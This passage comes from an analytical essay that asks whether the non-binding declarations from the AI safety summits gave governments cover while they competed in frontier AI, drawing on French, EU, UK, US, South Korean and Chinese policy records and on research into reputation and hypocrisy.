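Seoul deserves a better mark than Floridi gives it. He says the ministers assigned no regulatory responsibilities, but they recognized a role for themselves in managing the risks of models developed or used in their own jurisdictions, which is general but does identify who is responsible. In the annex to the leaders' declaration, ten countries and the EU also said they intended to "report progress" on safety science. The ministers also had a target date for proposals on thresholds. The UK government's press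 release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described the plan as a first step in "a wider push to develop global standards", which sounds iterative. But standards can be voluntary, and the ministers wrote nothing about a binding instrument.

The best argument that Seoul provided for follow-up is the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The promise names the companies and sets a date, and anyone can check whether the documents appeared. Floridi credits the Seoul Ministerial Statement with securing the companies' commitments, but the companies made them separately, and the ministers did not mention them. If each document is scored separately, the companies' text does fairly well, but the ministers' statement gets no credit for it. Seoul meets more of the indicators than Floridi allows if the summit is scored as a whole. Either way, it offers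 no route to binding law.

The preparations for the Paris summit support his verdict. The European Commission told EU governments on 19 November 2024 that the summit statements would be non-binding, about two weeks before those governments authorized it to negotiate their content. But national delegations discussed drafts at three meetings in January 2025, and the final version reflected their comments, which suggests that they cared about the wording and that the exercise was more than a ritual.

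| Indicator | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date or review | a further meeting, but no review of conduct | a further summit, but no review of conduct | no review of conduct | none |
| Timeline to a binding instrument | none | none, though proposals on thresholds had a target date | none | none |
| Responsibilities for identifiable actors | "respective" national policies, in general terms | ministers' role in managing frontier risks at home | nine countries launched a platform | none |
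| Monitoring or reporting by governments | none | an intention to report progress on safety science | none required | none |

Floridi is therefore right that the declarations were mostly substitutive, but his scoring does not show how far Seoul differs from New Delhi. He also has not shown that his four indicators are "necessary", as he claims, for soft law to lead to binding rules, because he does not apply them to the data protection frameworks he treats as a success. If those frameworks had no expiry date or timeline, the indicators are not necessary. He considers the OECD's AI principles arguably iterative largely because members review one another's performance, which satisfies only one or two of the indicators.

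A larger problem is that the crying wolf effect requires repeated alarms. Floridi writes that Bletchley, Seoul and Paris each "pledged historic cooperation on AI safety", but the Paris signatories wrote little about safety, and the word does not appear in the New Delhi text. The public may have grown tired of warnings, but the governments had also largely stopped giving them. A change of priorities would explain why they stopped, even if the warnings had lost no credibility.

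His few examples of AI governance with real consequences include export controls on advanced chips and rules that make developers report large training runs. Chip controls are also one of the main tools of frontier AI competition, so a government could satisfy his demand for consequences, at least on this point, by racing harder.

Floridi says his argument would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. That is a fair test but hard to apply, because there has been only one series of AI summits and nobody can observe how likely a treaty would have been without it. A rougher check is whether each text contained more of his indicators than the one before. Between Bletchley and Seoul, governments added a target date, a clearer statement of their own role and an intention to report progress. Someone judging in May 2024 could reasonably have called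 the series iterative, but all three additions had disappeared by New Delhi.

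## What did the signatories do to compete while they were signing?

Since the declarations left governments free to compete, a government could endorse one and subsidize data centres in the same week without violating it. The government may have used the text to help defend the subsidies. It may also have planned the data centres years earlier and been ready to build them anyway. The table pairs competitive measures from 2023 to 2025 with the text that the same government endorsed nearest in time.

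| Government | Competitive measure | Nearest text it endorsed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Biden) | tighter controls on chip exports, 17 October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 15 days before |
| South Korea | 26 trillion won for the chip industry, 23 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 2 days after |
| United States (Biden) | national security memorandum on AI, 24 October 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 5 months after |
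| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan, 13 January 2025 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | nearly 8 months after |
| France | €109 billion of private investment, 9 and 10 February 2025 | Paris Statement | 1 to 2 days before |
| European Union | InvestAI, 11 February 2025 | Paris Statement | same day |
| United States (Trump) | AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | New Delhi Declaration | 7 months before |
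| China | "AI Plus" programme, August 2025 | New Delhi Declaration | 6 months before |

Brunsson would expect one office to have negotiated the declaration and another to have managed the competition over AI. If the declaration was meant to deflect criticism, officials should also have cited it when critics challenged them. France has left the fullest record on both points.

### France: two audiences in two days

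On the eve of the Paris summit, President Macron said in a television interview that he would announce €109 billion of investment in AI over the next few years. According to the Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France*, he called it "exactly the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that President Trump had unveiled a few weeks earlier. The comparison roughly holds per head, since the United States has about five times as many people as France.

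The following evening, Macron closed the summit's first day with a speech, mainly to investors and entrepreneurs. "We are back in the race now," he said in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025). He promised to handle permits for data centres as France had handled the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, with one person in charge and a fixed timetable, and he wanted Europe to simplify its rules. He left regulation and the protection of the public interest for his meeting with the heads of state and government the next day, when the Élysée published the summit statement.

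The summit's timetable kept the two demands apart, much as Brunsson's Swedish towns did. But the same man addressed both audiences, and he did not hide from either what he told the other. He told the investors that France would keep defending copyright and protecting children. He also said, in a single sentence, that he was proud to be leading the summit with Prime Minister Modi to deliver an "inclusive message" and a willingness to invest more. Anyone could watch the speech or read it afterwards.

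Below the president, the work was more divided. The Élysée issued the statement, and Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, organized the summit. The prime minister's interministerial committee on AI set the domestic priorities. A task force helped companies find land and electricity for data centres. Its members were the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, the grid operator RTE and the investment promotion agency Business France. There is no sign that the task force had any say in the statement.

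Bouverot had worked on both international cooperation and France's plans to compete. Before Macron put her in charge of the summit in March 2024, she co-chaired the commission that wrote France's report on its national ambitions in AI, according to AFNU (2025), a French association that supports the United Nations. She would therefore have known what her government was planning.

### Where the €109 billion came from

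Macron had described the sum as private money, French and foreign, but some reports treated it as public spending. *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI* (Lennighan, 2025) called it a government commitment. In the list Reuters compiled from the Élysée and the companies, two backers account for almost two thirds of it. The United Arab Emirates might provide as much as €50 billion, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield planned €20 billion. Fluidstack, which rents out computing power for AI, had signed a memorandum with the French government for a supercomputer, with a first phase of €10 billion.

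Not all of this was new. Amazon had pledged its €1.2 billion in May 2024 at Choose France, an annual event for foreign investors. The telecoms group Iliad also used the Paris summit to publicize €3 billion of investment, which Lennighan identified as plans already under way.

The government itself made it cheaper and quicker to build data centres in France. It offered 35 sites in Business France's brochure for the summit, *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), some of which could take projects of up to one gigawatt. Large data centres could get a tax rebate of €10.50 per megawatt-hour if they met certain conditions, including on environmental performance. Projects with a high-voltage connection and steady demand could also get €5.70 per megawatt-hour off the network fee. A one-gigawatt site that ran at full load all year and qualified for both would save about €142 million annually. These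 measures count as frontier AI competition in the sense used here because they are government policy, whereas the €109 billion came mostly from outside the government, though the policy helped to attract it.

### Older plans, and less money than announced

France had been trying to lead in AI since 2018, five years before Bletchley. On 21 May 2024, the day France endorsed the Seoul Declaration, Macron gathered AI researchers and entrepreneurs at the Élysée. He confirmed AI as a strategic priority backed by nearly €2.5 billion and named nine new centres for research and training, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *France 2030 AI as an accelerator and differentiator for innovation*. The Paris summit was therefore at least the second time France signed a summit declaration and competed in AI within a couple of days.

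Officials had also chosen the data-centre sites before the summit opened. The prime minister's committee met on 6 February 2025, and *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) already mentions all 35 sites. EU governments finished voting on the text of the Paris statement that evening. There is no evidence in the record that the data-centre planners were waiting for the vote.

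Macron used the summit to announce a third phase of the national strategy, but the government settled the details only over the following months. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, reviewed the first two phases in a report available on Vie publique, an official information site. The auditors put state spending from 2018 to 2022 at €1.3 billion. For 2023 to 2025 the state had budgeted €1.1 billion, a third less than it first announced, and had used only 35 per cent of that by the end of June 2025.

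By these figures the state had paid out about €1.7 billion. The summit brochure says "more than €2.5 billion has been invested" since 2018. The government may have counted budgeted money as invested, which would explain much of the difference, but the brochure made France appear to be competing harder than it was. Antoine Valentin, an opposition member of parliament, made a related complaint in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government in July 2026. He wrote that the national coordinator for AI had left in July 2025 and that his successor arrived only in March 2026.

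Some of the French competition was also talk, which complicates the usual charge of hypocrisy, that cooperative words distract people from competitive deeds. Brunsson's theory allows for this, because a government may satisfy one group by promising to cooperate and another by promising to win, and then do little for either.

### What the minister said when challenged

Clara Chappaz, the junior minister for AI, appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the French lower house on 18 March 2025. The record (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025) is useful because she had to defend the declaration and the investments to people who disagreed with her.

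She presented the two as parts of one success, saying that the summit had strengthened the world's commitment to ethical AI and brought €109 billion for computing infrastructure. She also said the declaration was intended to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive areas, which overstated what a non-binding list of priorities could do. Céline Calvez, a member of Macron's party, went further and said that more than a hundred countries had signed, when the official count was 58. She may have been thinking of the declaration's opening paragraph, in which the Élysée mentions participants from over a hundred countries.

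Only one exchange looks much like cover. Michel Guiniot of the far-right National Rally brought up AI's energy use, and Chappaz pointed to the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France had launched at the summit with the UN and the EU. She then said the government was considering provisions to make it easier to build data centres, in a bill that the house would begin to debate the next day. The theory of counter-coupling would predict this sequence, in which a cooperative initiative is followed at once by help for data centres.

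Guiniot wanted France to suspend some of its climate commitments so that electricity would be cheaper and AI could grow faster. Christelle D'Intorni, from another party on the right, complained that a one-gigawatt campus was too small compared with the five gigawatts she attributed to Stargate. On the left, Arnaud Le Gall wanted stronger regulation and accused the government of helping to weaken European rules. He also objected that the €109 billion left little room for the state and that the Emirati investors were also backing OpenAI's Stargate. Chappaz answered him by citing France's need for computing power and existing EU laws on digital markets and online platforms, without mentioning the declaration.

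Hardly anyone in this committee wanted France to slow down, so there was little pressure for the declaration to relieve. But the hearing lasted one afternoon, and environmental groups or residents near the 35 sites may have reacted differently.

French officials did use one of the declaration's themes to defend the data centres. In the brochure, Macron argued that hosting large AI infrastructure in France would shrink the industry's worldwide carbon footprint, because French electricity is mostly nuclear. Business France puts emissions at 21.3 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in France in 2024, against an EU average of 292 grams in 2023. The argument is fair if the data centres would otherwise have been built in a country with dirtier power. If they would not have been built at all, global emissions still rise, though by less than if they were built in such a country. Macron was making this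 argument before the other governments signed the declaration, and he could have made it without one.

### A comparison without a declaration

A year later, the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique reported on progress in a press release, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). By 30 January 2026, officials had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them. Companies were seeking 28.6 gigawatts of power and had secured sites and grid commitments for 5.8. The ministry recalled the Paris summit as the moment when France made clear that powerful and responsible AI depends on domestic infrastructure, but it did not mention the declaration. Officials who valued the declaration as protection for their data centres would have had good reason to mention it.

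The Choose France event of 1 June 2026 offers a rough comparison, because governments signed no AI declaration there. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) reports that companies announced €93 billion of investment, of which €45 billion was a firm contract with the Japanese investor SoftBank. Most of the total was for AI data centres. Euronext's *Factbox major investment pledges Choose France summit* records that Brookfield raised its planned investment from €20 billion to €30 billion. The totals are not strictly comparable, since demand for data centres had grown by then and the 2026 figure includes other industries. Still, France could attract nearly as much money without a cooperative declaration as with one.

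The summit probably helped, because it gave companies a date by which to announce their plans and put the investors, the president and the world's press in one place. But it would have been just as useful if the diplomats had failed to agree on a statement.

Macron's interview and speech show that he meant to compete and wanted people to know it. No published document shows that he or his staff hoped the statement would shield the investments from criticism. A change of government cannot explain why France both signed and competed, because Macron was president from Bletchley to New Delhi.

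### The European Union on the same afternoon

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion, at the closing ceremony in Paris. Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* notes that she took advantage of having heads of state and industry in one room. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), €20 billion of the total was for "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. These would train "the most complex, very large, AI models", so the EU was competing in frontier AI, even narrowly defined.

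The Commission had also negotiated the summit statement for the EU, though different departments may have handled the statement and the investment plan.

Like the French sum, the €200 billion was partly a new name for older plans. The initial EU money was to come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research. The Commission had proposed the smaller "AI factories" in January 2024 and chosen the first seven that December, before the Paris summit. The gigafactories moved slowly. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Commission and the European Investment Bank were still preparing the financing, with a formal call for bids planned for early 2026.

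Von der Leyen called the plan a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries share. She described a competitive programme as cooperation, and she probably meant it, since European governments would pool their money to compete with everyone else.

### Britain: a reputation for safety

The British government had chosen light regulation of AI well before it hosted the Bletchley summit, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts. In 2021 it published a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and in 2022 it told existing regulators to govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. After the release of ChatGPT, concern grew that this approach was too weak. The government responded by creating a safety institute and hosting the summit, but it did not regulate how companies develop frontier models.

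This sequence fits counter-coupling better than anything in the French record. People pressed for action, and the government responded visibly but did not regulate. The pressure continued, and in July 2024, eight months after Bletchley, the Labour Party won the election with a promise to regulate the most powerful models. If the declaration had satisfied those who wanted binding rules, Labour would have had less reason to promise regulation.

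Labour has not yet kept its promise of stricter rules, and its policy became more openly competitive under the same prime minister. Ritchie and his co-authors found no frontier AI law in 2025, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for twenty times as much public computing power by 2030. On 14 February, three days after declining to sign in Paris, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it not to work on bias or freedom of speech.

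The separation that Brunsson would expect is hard to find. The science and technology department published the Bletchley Declaration with the Foreign Office and Downing Street, and later took charge of the Action Plan. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped prepare the summit as the prime minister's representative, wrote the plan. Like Bouverot in France, he had worked on both halves of the policy.

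When Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, introduced the plan, he wrote that Britain had a responsibility to lead in seizing the opportunities of AI, "as we have done on AI safety". This is the closest any official in the six cases came to using a safety record to support a competitive policy. Kyle did not cite the declaration, and he was not answering a critic. He presented Britain's safety record as a reason to trust it with the next task. A reputation used in this way could make competition easier by impressing supporters, without needing to quieten critics as counter-coupling does.

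The idea that a middle-sized power could use summits to keep its standing in the AI race is also older than any of the declarations. In 2018 a House of Lords committee worried that Britain could not match American and Chinese investment. It suggested that the country could instead convene international discussions, starting with a summit in London by the end of 2019.

### The United States before and after the change of president

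The Biden administration used the Bletchley summit to announce a US safety institute within the Department of Commerce. Fifteen days earlier, another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had tightened controls on chip exports to China. In this case separate units did handle the two policies, although both units reported to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

The bureau first imposed the controls in October 2022, more than a year before Bletchley, so the declaration could not have made them possible. The bureau defended them by pointing to the Chinese military's use of advanced chips. Two days before the summit, Biden also acted on safety at home by signing an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This legal duty was stronger than anything in the Bletchley text.

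A year later, both aims appeared in the title of Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which mentions American leadership in AI and the technology's safety. In it, Biden told agencies to speed up the construction of AI infrastructure and made the safety institute the companies' main point of contact for voluntary testing. His officials seem to have believed that a country has to lead in AI to make it safe. That belief is convenient for a leading country, but they stated it publicly and acted on both parts of it, so this was not a case of one office talking while another acted.

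Donald Trump dropped much of the safety policy but kept up the competition by different means. He revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June the Department of Commerce removed "safety" from the institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which aimed to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and sell American AI abroad.

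Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation to New Delhi, was one of the three officials who presented the Action Plan. The plan was seven months old when his government endorsed the summit declaration, and he had rejected global governance of AI the day before. That rejection seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the administration wanted the declaration as cover.

### South Korea: two days between the declaration and the money

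On 23 May 2024, two days after co-chairing the leaders' session in Seoul, President Yoon Suk Yeol announced a 26 trillion won (about $19 billion) support package for South Korea's chip industry, much of it in loans. South Korean companies make chips for many purposes, so not all of this concerns frontier AI, but their products include the memory chips that AI data centres depend on.

The short interval proves little, because in April, six weeks before the summit, Yoon had already promised 9.4 trillion won for AI and AI chips by 2027 and said that he wanted South Korea among the world's top three countries in AI. He announced the money and chaired the talks himself, so again the spending and the talks were not separated at the top of government.

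After the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, South Korean voters elected Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party, who had campaigned on 100 trillion won of investment in AI. South Korea, Britain and the United States all replaced the leaders who had endorsed the Seoul Declaration, and their successors competed at least as openly. The race began under the leaders who signed, though a change of government may explain particular reversals, such as the end of Biden's reporting rule.

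### China's use for cooperative language

China's national programme is older than the summits too. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ritchie and his co-authors think the plan was partly prompted by AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that had beaten the world champion at the board game Go. The Ministry of Science and Technology housed the office that coordinated the plan. When its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, spoke for cooperation at Bletchley, the ministry had been organizing the national effort for six years.

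The State Council followed this in August 2025 with "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy. International cooperation is one of its six fields of action, alongside industry and scientific research. Like Biden's memorandum, the document contains both aims.

Evidence of intent is thinner for China than for the other countries, because its ministers do not face opposition questions like those that Chappaz answered. But its Global AI Governance Initiative suggests what the government wanted from cooperative language. Xi Jinping presented the initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. It calls for countries to develop AI together and objects to technological monopolies and to barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain. Two weeks later China attended the Bletchley summit, and it later endorsed a text in New Delhi on affordable access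 to AI for all countries. A norm of open access suited China, whose companies could not buy the best American chips. The government could quote the norm against its main rival while continuing to build up its own industry.

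## Did signing spare governments any loss of reputation?

China's promotion of a norm of open access could embarrass the United States only if American officials, or people whose support they needed, cared that their country was breaking it. Likewise, signing a declaration could protect a government's reputation only if racing to develop AI would otherwise have harmed it. Scholars disagree about how much a government loses when it breaks its word, and most of them have studied binding treaties.

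### Reputation as collateral

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman assumed that states are selfish and have no particular affection for international law, but still found reasons for them to obey it. The political scientist Thompson lists three: reciprocity (fear that others will stop cooperating in return), retaliation (fear that others will punish the violator), and reputation (the need to look trustworthy to future partners). Guzman put most weight on reputation, giving it an unusually large role. A good record helps a state because others will make agreements with it that they would refuse to an unreliable state.

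He thought this could sustain even agreements on shared problems such as climate change, where retaliation works badly. A country that answers pollution with more pollution harms itself, but every member can lower its opinion of the polluter without harming itself. He compared the damage to a state's reputation to ripples on a lake, greatest in the area where the state broke its word and weaker in areas further away.

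Brewster (2009) points out in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that Guzman was writing about reputation for keeping legal obligations. The summit declarations create no legal obligations, so a government that ignored a declaration would lose no reputation in Guzman's sense. Brewster distinguishes this from a reputation as a "good global citizen", which a state can lose by declining to take on obligations at all. Signing an AI declaration could improve a government's reputation as a good global citizen, but other governments can learn little from that about which promises it will keep.

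Some non-binding texts carry weight because they interpret a binding rule. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives the example of international tribunals, whose interpretations of a rule can affect every state subject to it, including those not party to the dispute. The summit declarations do not interpret a treaty, so they gain no weight in this way.

### Why the damage may stay small

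In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) doubted that a state has a single reputation. The same state often keeps some agreements much more reliably than others, and its partners can see this. If every broken promise affected every other agreement, we would expect states to keep nearly all their agreements.

They illustrated the point with a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build a simple website. A customer who has just met him may decide he is untrustworthy and cancel a plan to let him look after the house. A neighbour who has employed him for years will conclude only that he is bad at programming.

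According to Downs and Jones, breaking an agreement should lower a state's reputation only for agreements that face similar changes in cost and that the state values no more than the one it broke. Suppose a government values a research agreement at 2 and a defence alliance at 20, and each normally costs it 1 to keep. If both costs rise to 5, it will drop the research agreement and keep the alliance. This gives its allies no new reason to worry. If it dropped the alliance instead, its research partners would have good reason to worry, because it values their agreement less.

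Any government probably places a non-binding AI declaration near the bottom of its priorities, so disregarding one should do little harm to its reputation in trade or defence. The harm could be greater within AI policy, because in 2023 governments had almost no record of keeping or breaking promises about frontier AI, so they had little to judge one another by.

Downs and Jones also separate reputation from retaliation. If China answered American chip controls with restrictions of its own, that would be retaliation. The United States would lose reputation if, say, Brazil became less willing to enter an AI agreement with it.

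Brewster adds that governments make the decisions, while the reputation supposedly belongs to the state. A government with two years left in office may care little about damage that its successors will bear. Foreign observers can also see when a government changes. Brewster gives the example of the damage to the United States' reputation from its treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. A new president could repair it fairly easily if observers blamed the Bush administration, but it would take much longer if they blamed American voters or the powers of the presidency. Similarly, observers who saw Donald Trump abandon Joe Biden's AI safety policy could reasonably blame the change of president and draw no conclusion about the value of American signatures in general.

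The usual penalty for a bad reputation is exclusion from future agreements, but Brewster argues that this is counterproductive when solving a problem requires everyone's participation. Expelling a heavy polluter from a climate treaty would make the climate worse. A summit on frontier AI that shut out the United States or China would lose one of the two leading powers. India gladly accepted an American endorsement a year after the US declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

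Her most serious complaint is that scholars rarely say how to measure a loss of reputation, so they can explain any outcome by assuming a larger or smaller loss. The theory of cover has the same weakness. If nobody criticizes a signatory for racing, the theory's supporters can say that the declaration worked, and if many people do, they can say that the criticism would have been worse without it.

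### How much hypocrisy can a leading power afford?

*Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (Finnemore 2008) examines why a state with far more power than any other still often fails to get its way. Part of Finnemore's answer is that power works better when others accept it as legitimate, and a leading state earns that acceptance by professing principles. Those principles will sometimes conflict with its interests. Hypocrisy used with judgement helps the state combine the two, but unrestrained hypocrisy undermines its legitimacy.

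Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore applied this to the United States in an essay excerpted in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013). They argued that hypocrisy is central to American soft power, meaning the country's ability to get others to accept its actions as legitimate, and that American hypocrisy matters more than other countries' because the United States built much of the order those countries live in. They expected the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden to make the pretence harder to keep up. Drezner, in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, thinks in retrospect that they exaggerated the damage.

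In essays from 2017 and 2018, Farrell and Finnemore argued that Trump was no hypocrite, that this was bad for the international order, and that he was too crude to use hypocrisy well. His administration's conduct at New Delhi fits that description. It openly rejected global governance of AI, so it had few pretences left for anyone to expose. On this view, it also gave up most of the legitimacy that a careful hypocrite might have gained from signing.

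Finnemore's argument helps explain why a leading power would want to sign a cooperative text, but she doesn't say how much hypocrisy is too much. She was also writing about a world with one dominant power, whereas two rival powers lead in AI.

### What a pledge does to public opinion

Experiments can test part of this, because researchers can randomly assign who reads about a promise. Several of the most relevant experiments concern the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own target and faces no legal or economic penalty for missing it.

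For *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2019), Tingley and Tomz asked 2,230 American adults in late 2018 to imagine that the US had either joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25 per cent within ten years, or refused to join. Respondents then chose between pairs of policies drawn from three options: cutting emissions by 25 per cent, which would add $32 a month to household energy costs; cutting them by 10 per cent, which would add $10 a month; and doing nothing. A further 1,248 people read about a pledge of either 10 or 30 per cent. The table shows the percentage who preferred the first policy in each pair.

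| Choice | No pledge | Pledge of 10% | Pledge of 25% | Pledge of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut over doing nothing | 64 | 76 | 78 | 69 |
| 25% cut over 10% cut | 36 | 28 | 65 | 57 |
| 10% cut over doing nothing | 74 | 84 | 75 | 71 |

The 25 per cent pledge raised support for the matching policy by 14 points against doing nothing and by 29 points against the smaller cut. Telling some respondents that the agreement contained no penalties made no difference. A non-binding declaration may therefore still raise expectations, which is a problem for a government that wants to sign and then do the opposite.

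The result for the 10 per cent pledge fits the theory of cover better. Support for the larger cut over the smaller one fell from 36 to 28 per cent, apparently because the smaller cut now counted as keeping a promise. A weak AI declaration might likewise make a safety institute look sufficient and reduce support for binding rules. But even the small pledge made people less willing to accept doing nothing.

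The results apply only partly to AI. Respondents could check a policy against a percentage, but the AI declarations contain no such number. The respondents in the "no pledge" group also read that the US had refused to join, so the experiment compares signing with refusing. Testing whether signing an AI declaration protects a government's reputation would also require a group that read nothing about an agreement.

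### What criticism does

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested what happens when foreign countries condemn a government that has made such a pledge. Their first experiment, also in 2018, had 2,884 American participants. All read that the US had promised a 25 per cent cut, and half also read that many countries had said the US should be ashamed of itself.

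Criticism changed approval little when the government did nothing (17 per cent without criticism, 16 per cent with it) or when it kept its promise (73 per cent without, 70 per cent with). It had a large effect only when the government cut emissions by 5 per cent, a fifth of what it had promised, lowering approval from 64 to 42 per cent. The researchers suggest that people are easiest to persuade when they have mixed feelings about what a government has done.

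The government could limit the damage by apologizing. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, an apology and a promise to do more reduced the loss from 22 points to 8. A response telling foreigners not to meddle, shown to another 1,214 people, reduced it only to 16. In a fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, it made little difference whether the critics were American allies.

Short of keeping its promise in full, a government accused of neglecting AI safety would best protect its reputation with a visible half-measure. In the experiment, the 5 per cent cut raised approval by 47 points without foreign criticism and by 26 points with it. Only about one person in six approved of a government that signed and then did nothing. This suggests that Britain's safety institute did more for its government's reputation than the Bletchley Declaration did. However, all the participants read about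 a government that had signed, so the results do not show whether one that had never signed would have fared better or worse.

It is also unclear which of the three cases an AI signatory fits. Most signatories that are racing to develop AI are keeping their promises as the declarations word them, and critics made little difference when a government had kept its promises. People who thought the declarations promised more might see a half-kept promise, and they could be open to persuasion.

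All this assumes that voters hear about the criticism, as the participants did. Tingley and Tomz warn that people with little interest in politics might never notice it. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of more than 800 people registered for UN climate conferences, in which 77 per cent supported shaming countries and 57 per cent expected it to have a substantial effect. They were judging a system in which governments report their emissions in a common format. AI summit governments file no comparable reports, so critics have to find the evidence themselves.

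### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale ran five online studies for *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) and concluded that people dislike hypocrites for falsely signaling their own virtue, which may bother people more than the inconsistency itself.

In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants read about misconduct such as a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they knew nothing about how that character behaved. In the second, condemning a bad act improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to commit it. In the third, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music and condemned the practice than of someone who did so but denied it.

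The fourth study is the most relevant to the summits. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The final study showed that hypocrites have to admit to the fault they condemn, because admitting to a different, equally serious one did not help.

If people judge governments the same way, those that raced openly should have suffered no extra penalty for hypocrisy. Gina Raimondo acknowledged at Bletchley that nations were competing, and Emmanuel Macron boasted about it in Paris. The declarations also warned about dangerous AI without condemning the race to build it, so signing was a fairly weak signal that a government was not racing. But the participants were judging individuals they had just read about, and citizens may judge their own government differently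 because they support a party or fear a foreign rival.

*On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, another psychology paper, however, reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total, in which people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, could suffer more reputational damage than hypocrites who rejected lying altogether. Unlike honest hypocrites, who admit falling short of a principle but still uphold it, these people had weakened the principle itself. A government might therefore lose more by announcing that it will put safety first unless a rival gets ahead than by promising safety and quietly making exceptions. At Bletchley, governments instead made a firm-sounding statement but left themselves room with the phrase "as appropriate", which few voters would read.

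### Who complained, and about what?

Public reaction to the summits came mostly from people who follow AI policy closely. Many were scathing, so signing earned governments little credit with them, but they mostly blamed governments for weak texts and badly run events. António Guterres did criticize the AI race itself in New Delhi, though on the grounds that developing nations were missing out. Hardly anyone compared a government's signature with its subsidies or chip controls, which suggests that the declarations did little to protect governments or to expose them to new criticism.

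The evidence that signing protected governments from criticism in parliament is also weak. Few of the French deputies who questioned Clara Chappaz wanted a slowdown in the first place, and Labour still campaigned for stricter rules after the UK signed the Bletchley Declaration.

A wider audience may still have mistaken the governments' activity for protection, as Luciano Floridi fears. A trade magazine, a British trade body and a member of the French parliament all described one of the declarations as stronger or more widely supported than it was. They knew a summit had taken place but had apparently not read its declaration closely.

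If signing earned governments undeserved credit, it was probably among people such as legislators, business readers and officials in other fields. Experts had read the declarations, and many voters may never have heard of them. Other governments were even harder to mislead, because their diplomats had helped write the declarations and knew how little they required. There is no direct evidence, however, that legislators and others like them criticized AI competition less after a declaration, so the experts' mockery remains the better-documented reaction.

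### Was there any stigma to escape?

A simpler explanation for the lack of criticism may be that most people see nothing wrong with competing over AI. Leaders usually hide what they expect voters to dislike, yet Macron and South Korea's Lee Jae-myung both publicized their plans for AI investment. If racing is popular at home, signing a declaration cannot have spared a government any criticism there.

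The policies governments use to compete in frontier AI may not be equally popular, though. Voters may welcome a data centre for its jobs, or oppose one that would stand near their homes. Governments would find it harder to boast about weakening a safety test to help a company launch sooner. Chip controls may damage a government's reputation little at home but a lot abroad. China objected to such barriers before and after Bletchley, so signing did not spare the United States that complaint, although nobody can say whether China would have complained more loudly if the United States had not signed.

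Polls on whether people want their country to lead in AI, or whether they want international rules, cannot settle whether signing protected a government's reputation. Someone can reasonably want both, and a person who supports international rules might still not blame a government for racing without them. Pollsters could usefully ask what respondents would think of a government that weakened a safeguard to keep up with a rival, and whether they would think differently if it had signed a declaration.

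### An experiment that could settle it

Tingley and Tomz's method would suit this question well. Researchers could describe a fictional government to a large sample and randomly vary both its response to a summit and what it does afterward. The government would sign a declaration worded like Bletchley's, refuse to sign it, or, in a third version, have no summit to attend. It would then either keep a rule that delays risky models until outside experts have tested them, or drop the rule so that its companies can beat a foreign rival. Participants would say whether they approve and whether they would sign a petition for binding rules.

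The penalty for racing is the difference in approval between a government that keeps the rule and one that drops it. This penalty is P₀ when there is no summit and P₁ when the government has signed, so signing reduces the penalty by P₀ − P₁.

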